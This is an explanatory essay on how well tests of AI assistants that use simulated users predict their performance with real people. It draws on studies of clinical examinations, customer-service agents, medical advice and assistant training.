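Suppose an assistant gets Dana to mention her operation in 90 of 100 test conversations. It may not do the same for most real people in her position, even if it never suspects a test, because they may say less than Dana, misunderstand a question or ignore the advice. A more modest hope is that the better of two assistants in the test will also be better with real people, even if both score lower with them.

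### What a clinical examination predicts

*Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2007) studied 3,424 doctors who took the Canadian licensing examination with standardized patients between 1993 and 1996 and then practiced in Ontario or Quebec. By 2005, patients had filed 1,116 complaints against these doctors, of which regulators upheld 696. The table compares doctors whose scores differ by two standard deviations, roughly the gap between a strong candidate and a weak one. The last row comes from a separate written examination.

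| Score | Reliability | Complaints against the lower-scoring doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Communication with patients | 0.41 | 38% more |
| History taking and physical examination | 0.66 | 2% fewer |
| Problem solving | 0.54 | 2% more |
| Written test of clinical decisions | 0.64 | 51% more |

The communication score predicted complaints. The quarter of doctors with the lowest scores had 4.26 upheld complaints per 100 years of practice, compared with 2.51 for the highest quarter. This difference is useful for comparing groups of doctors but of little use for judging any one of them, since most doctors with low scores get through a typical year without a complaint. Examiners judged communication in only three or four of the 20 cases, so a more reliable score might have predicted complaints better.

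The history-taking score, which comes closest to measuring whether a doctor can uncover hidden facts, had no relationship with complaints. Low reliability can't explain this, because the communication score was even less reliable and did predict complaints. Tamblyn and colleagues suggest focusing the examination on information that is critical to the case and that doctors tend to miss. The written test of clinical decisions already did this, and it predicted complaints best.

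Complaints are also a poor measure of what a doctor failed to find out, because the patient may not realize that anything went wrong. The lack of a relationship with complaints is therefore weak evidence that skill at eliciting facts in an exam doesn't carry over to practice, but the study provides no evidence that it does.

*Trainee Physician Milestone Ratings and Patient Complaints in Early Posttraining Practice* (Han, Hamstra and colleagues, 2023), a larger American study, followed 9,340 doctors. Those whose training programs had rated their communication and professionalism below the target for graduation were more likely to receive complaints in their first year of practice. But these ratings came from the programs, not from an examination with actors, so they don't show what a few scripted cases can predict.

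### How simulated customers differ from people

The Canadian candidates talked to human actors, but most AI tests replace the actor with a language model, so the tester also has to know how closely that model resembles a person. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (March 2026), Carnegie Mellon researchers had 451 people and 31 models play customers in the same 165 airline and retail tasks, with the same AI agent serving all of them.

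The researchers combined six comparisons into an index from 0 to 100. Four of these concern the customers' behavior. For each kind of behavior, the researchers calculated

$$\text{likeness} = \frac{2 \min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100$$

where *M* is how often the model does something and *H* is how often people do. People were polite in 15.3% of their messages and GPT-4o in 49.0%, so GPT-4o's likeness for politeness is 2 × 15.3 / (15.3 + 49.0) × 100, or about 48. The other two comparisons cover how often the agent succeeded and how the customers rated it. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of any model.

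| Part of the index | People compared with other people | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Style, such as politeness and length | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Amount of information per message | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification and uncertainty | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reactions to problems | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Success rate of the agent | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| Average | 92.7 | 76.0 |

Style and ratings account for about two-thirds of the gap between 76.0 and 92.7. Neither matters much when testing whether an assistant can uncover a hidden fact. A simulated Dana could be far too polite and still keep quiet about her operation until the assistant asks, so testers should check the separate parts of the index before choosing a model to play her.

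The timing of information matters most here, and models playing users tend to give all of it early. In the paper's illustration, a simulated customer opens with a full name, an email address, an order number and a date, which leaves the agent little to ask. A person just asks for help with a return and gives a first name. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people, but it completed more with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with some of them. A script with disclosure rules should reduce this problem if the simulated user follows them, but audits show that it often doesn't.

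Telling a model to behave more like a person doesn't reliably make it do so. The researchers tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, using a prompt based on their findings. Some of the model's habits moved closer to people's, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This was one small experiment, so a better prompt might still work.

Seshadri and colleagues found that the agent's scores varied by 9 points depending on which model played the customer. They also studied which real customers a simulated customer represents. They recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 retail tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, ranging from tasks the agent had always failed with a simulated customer to tasks it had always completed.

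Across the six levels, the agent's average success rate was 50% with simulated customers, by design, and 45.2% with Americans. The averages are close only because large errors partly canceled out. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. Luck may explain some of the first result, since an agent that fails a task five times in a row will sometimes succeed on a later attempt. Luck is less likely to explain the second, because 60% is close to the agent's usual success rate.

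The errors also differed between groups of Americans:

| | Standard American English speakers | African American Vernacular English speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's success rate | 50.6% | 39.4% |
| Success rate, aged 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% |
| Average error of the simulated customer | 11.7 points | 20.3 points |

Testing with only simulated customers would not have revealed that the agent served one group worse. The figure of 33.4% comes from just 22 people, but the difference between the two groups as a whole is unlikely to be due to chance. Changing the simulated customers' prompts can help a little. For example, when Seshadri and colleagues told them to be less polite, the errors shrank for groups where they had been especially large.

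Simulated customers can also mislead developers about what to fix. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers, but only 24.5% of those with people. With people, the customer was usually at fault, for example because they had misunderstood the task or done only part of it. For this reason, *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) argues that a simulated user should reproduce which conversations fail and how, as well as the average success rate.

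People in both customer-service studies were also playing a role. Their instructions gave them the facts they needed as customers, and nobody was waiting for a real refund or felt ashamed of the reason for a return. The studies therefore measure how much models differ from people who are acting. Real users might hold back more than either the models or the actors.

Simulated users may seem more human in some settings than in others. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four people read pairs of programming sessions, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, and tried to pick the real one. They picked the simulated user 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But a simulated user who fools readers may still reveal facts sooner than a real one would.

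Some habits of simulated users could give a hidden fact away. In *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), simulated users described what they were about to do in 23.8% of their remarks, compared with 1.3% for people. The human figure comes from only 154 remarks, but the difference is very large. If the simulated Dana had this habit, she might say that she was going to hand in the letter and then rest before her operation.

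### Medical advice for the general public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) compared models working alone, with people and with simulated patients. Doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, such as gallstones and pneumonia. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. Each person read up to two scenarios as if they were the patient, then named the conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance.

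| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better at choosing a level of care than those who used their usual sources, and they did worse at naming medical conditions. The models' medical knowledge therefore didn't help much when people had to describe the problem and interpret the reply themselves.

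Incomplete information was part of the problem. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only some of the relevant facts. The user added more symptoms later in only seven of these, either because the model asked or unprompted. One user seems to have withheld information on purpose, to check the model's suggestions against it.

But accuracy fell at least as much between the models' replies and people's final answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, down from 95% when they had the whole scenario, yet fewer than 35% of people's final answers included one. Models offered an average of 2.21 possible conditions, about a third of them correct, and people had trouble picking the right one. An assistant could elicit every fact from Dana and still fail a real user who doesn't understand why the insurance matters.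 To detect this, a tester has to ask people what they plan to do after the conversation, because the assistant's reply doesn't show whether they understood it.

Simulated patients did better than real people on average, and their scores poorly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. When simulated patients scored 10 percentage points higher on one scenario than on another, people chose the right level of care only about 2 or 3 percentage points more often. Simulated patients' success at naming conditions had no relationship to people's success.

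The increase for level of care is small partly because people's scores varied less from one scenario to another than the simulated patient's did. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patient was right all ten times or wrong all ten times. Even if both groups had found the same scenarios hard, people's scores would therefore have risen by less than 10 points. This doesn't explain why there was no relationship at all for conditions, although with ten scenarios per model the researchers could have missed a weak one.

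The simulated patient was also much cruder than Dana. It was GPT-4o, given the whole scenario and told to use simple language, keep its messages fairly short and invent nothing. It had no rules about what to hold back. The study is therefore good evidence against relying on this kind of simulated patient, but it doesn't test whether one with disclosure rules based on what people actually leave out would better predict real users' results.

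The models were also from 2024, and newer ones may question people more effectively. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* is more encouraging. AMIE, Google's medical interviewer, questioned patients with urgent concerns at a primary care clinic. Its diagnoses and treatment plans were similar in overall quality to the doctors', although it couldn't see the patients' records. The patients were real and had their own reasons to keep quiet, but again a good diagnosis doesn't show how much they left unsaid.

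### When practice with simulated users helps

An assistant may still learn something useful from an unrealistic simulated user. M R and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to clarify requests for pictures, and rewarded it for the share of missing details it recovered from their simulated user. When the model could ask one question per missing detail, training raised that share from 27.7% to 78.2%. Training made almost no difference when the model couldn't ask anything, so the improvement came from asking better questions rather than guessing better.

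The researchers then tested the trained and untrained models with 76 people in a preregistered study. Each person did six rounds, three with each model, for 456 rounds in total. In each round, participants looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a matching picture, and answered up to 15 questions, one at a time, stopping whenever they liked.

| Average per round | Untrained model | Trained model |
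|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time taken | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in similarity, written description | 0.0177 | 0.0350 |
| Gain in similarity, finished picture | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

Gains are measured from the participant's first request to the final result, on a scale where 1 means identical to the target. They roughly doubled with the trained model, even though participants answered about two fewer questions. The questions and answers were longer, but each round was quicker.

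The advantage was smaller with people than in simulation. Training improved the similarity measures by 0.040 to 0.195 with simulated users, but by only 0.014 to 0.034 with people. One likely reason is that people wrote fairly detailed requests, with a median of 74 words, so the model had less to recover. The number of questions also differed from the simulation. When the trained model could decide when to stop, it asked simulated users more questions than the untrained model did, but people chose to answer fewer questions from the trained model than from the untrained one.

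This trial is the best evidence that questioning skills learned from simulated users can help real people, but it covers only one task. The missing details were more like a budget the user leaves out than a visa the user hides, since participants could see the photograph the whole time and had no reason to conceal anything in it. The assistant also asked a question every turn until the person stopped answering, so the trial tested whether it asked good questions but not whether it knew when to ask one. The assistant would need both skills to help the user with the visa.

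Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* that training an assistant with a simulated user doesn't always help. They trained copies of the same small assistant with different simulated users. One was an ordinary model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model after further training (fine-tuning) on messages people had typed to chatbots. Each assistant then talked to several simulated users, and model judges scored the conversations out of 100.

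| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-playing user | Trained with fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on other conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

In one study, 283 people compared two assistants' replies side by side while working on a piece of writing. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user to the untrained assistant 58.1% of the time, but preferred the one trained with the role-playing user only 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. A tester who used only the role-playing user would have missed this difference and judged the two trained assistants equally good.

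Suh and colleagues suggest testing an assistant with simulated users it didn't train with, as a cheap substitute for people. The table supports this, because tests with both fine-tuned users showed a difference that tests with the role-playing user didn't. But the fine-tuned users also gave the assistant trained with the role-playing user about 12 points more than the untrained one, an improvement that people didn't notice. Agreement between several simulated users is reassuring, but they can all be wrong in the same direction.

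M R and colleagues also used a role-playing user, yet their training did help people. The reward may explain why. Theirs counted specific missing details, so the simulated user only had to answer factual questions correctly. Suh and colleagues rewarded the general quality of a conversation, which depends much more on how realistically the user reacts. If this is right, an unrealistic user should distort a test that counts hidden facts less than a test of general helpfulness. But the two studies differ in many other ways, and neither measured whether people revealed something they had been holding back.

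### One Dana or several

Testers can compare scores fairly if every assistant meets the same Dana, but real people with Dana's problem vary. Some would mention the operation in their first message, while others would resent a question about their health. Much of the difficulty of drawing out a fact comes from not knowing which kind of person is asking, and a script with a single Dana removes that difficulty.

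Testers can keep much of this variety and still compare assistants fairly. Standardization requires every assistant to face the same set of users, but those users can differ from one another as much as the tester likes. In the invented example below, three versions of Dana hide the same facts but have different manners. The percentages show how often each assistant gets her to mention the operation.

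| Version of Dana | Share of real users like her | First assistant | Second assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers freely | 30% | 95% | 80% |
| In a hurry | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Wary | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| Weighted average | | 55.5% | 64% |

The first assistant wins by 15 points when tested with only the first Dana, but loses by 8.5 points when tested with all three, weighted by how common each one is.

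In *Advancing AI Trustworthiness Through Patient Simulation*, Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026) used simulated patients to test an AI tool that helps people choose an antidepressant. They combined medical histories with several levels of health literacy and with cooperative, distracted or adversarial behavior. The tool's top match for a medical fact was right 81.9% of the time for patients with the highest literacy but only 47.6% of the time for those with the lowest, a gap that would not have shown up in a test with a single articulate patient.

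Simulated variety has limits, however. In that study, a model imitated low literacy, so the true gap could be larger or smaller. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites research in which groups of simulated customers differed less than groups of real ones. Suh and colleagues found that giving the role-playing user different personalities helped only partly. On a benchmark made from real conversations, an assistant trained with this user beat the untrained one 61.3% of the time, compared with 68.4% for one trained with the fine-tuned user.

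Fine-tuned users, however, are harder to keep to a script. UserLM-8B, an earlier model fine-tuned on similar conversations, scored only 62.0 on the Carnegie Mellon index, which the researchers attribute to its difficulty following complicated roles. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) presents a successor, UserLM-2.0, meant to do both. It covered 99.4% of the required content when a task had a single part. With five parts, though, only 36.6% of its conversations were valid, meaning they conveyed the whole task, sounded natural and met the other quality requirements. Dana has a request, a clue and four hidden facts, so for now a tester would probably do better with a model that follows her script reliably, even if it sounds a little artificial.

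Testers need real people as well as simulated users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* recommends using simulated users to compare assistants across many tasks, then having people do a smaller set that covers every subject and includes easy and hard tasks. Testers should report whether the assistants rank in the same order with people as with simulated users. If they also use the human conversations to improve the simulated user, they should check the improved version against different people.

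A small human sample can't settle close comparisons. If 100 people tried each assistant in the example, the margin of error on the 8.5-point difference would be about 13.5 points. Reducing it to 8.5 points would require about 250 people per assistant. A small sample is more useful for checking whether Dana discloses information as real people would. A tester can show people her situation and the questions that assistants typically ask her, then count how many would mention the operation in reply. If Dana reveals it in answer to "Is there anything else I should know?" far more often than they do, the disclosure rule needs to change. The same human answers can be used for every assistant in the test.

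These people would still be acting, like those in the customer-service studies. To study facts that users really hold back, a tester could recruit people who actually need a letter, a budget or a travel plan, and randomly assign each person to an assistant. After the conversation, participants would privately fill out a questionnaire about circumstances that often matter, such as insurance, immigration status and health, and could skip any question. The tester could then check which of these circumstances came up in the conversation. The questionnaire has to come afterward because asking about insurance beforehand would remind users to mention it.

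This design gives up the fixed case and needs many participants. If one request in ten involved a hidden fact, 1,000 participants would provide only about 100 conversations with anything to uncover.
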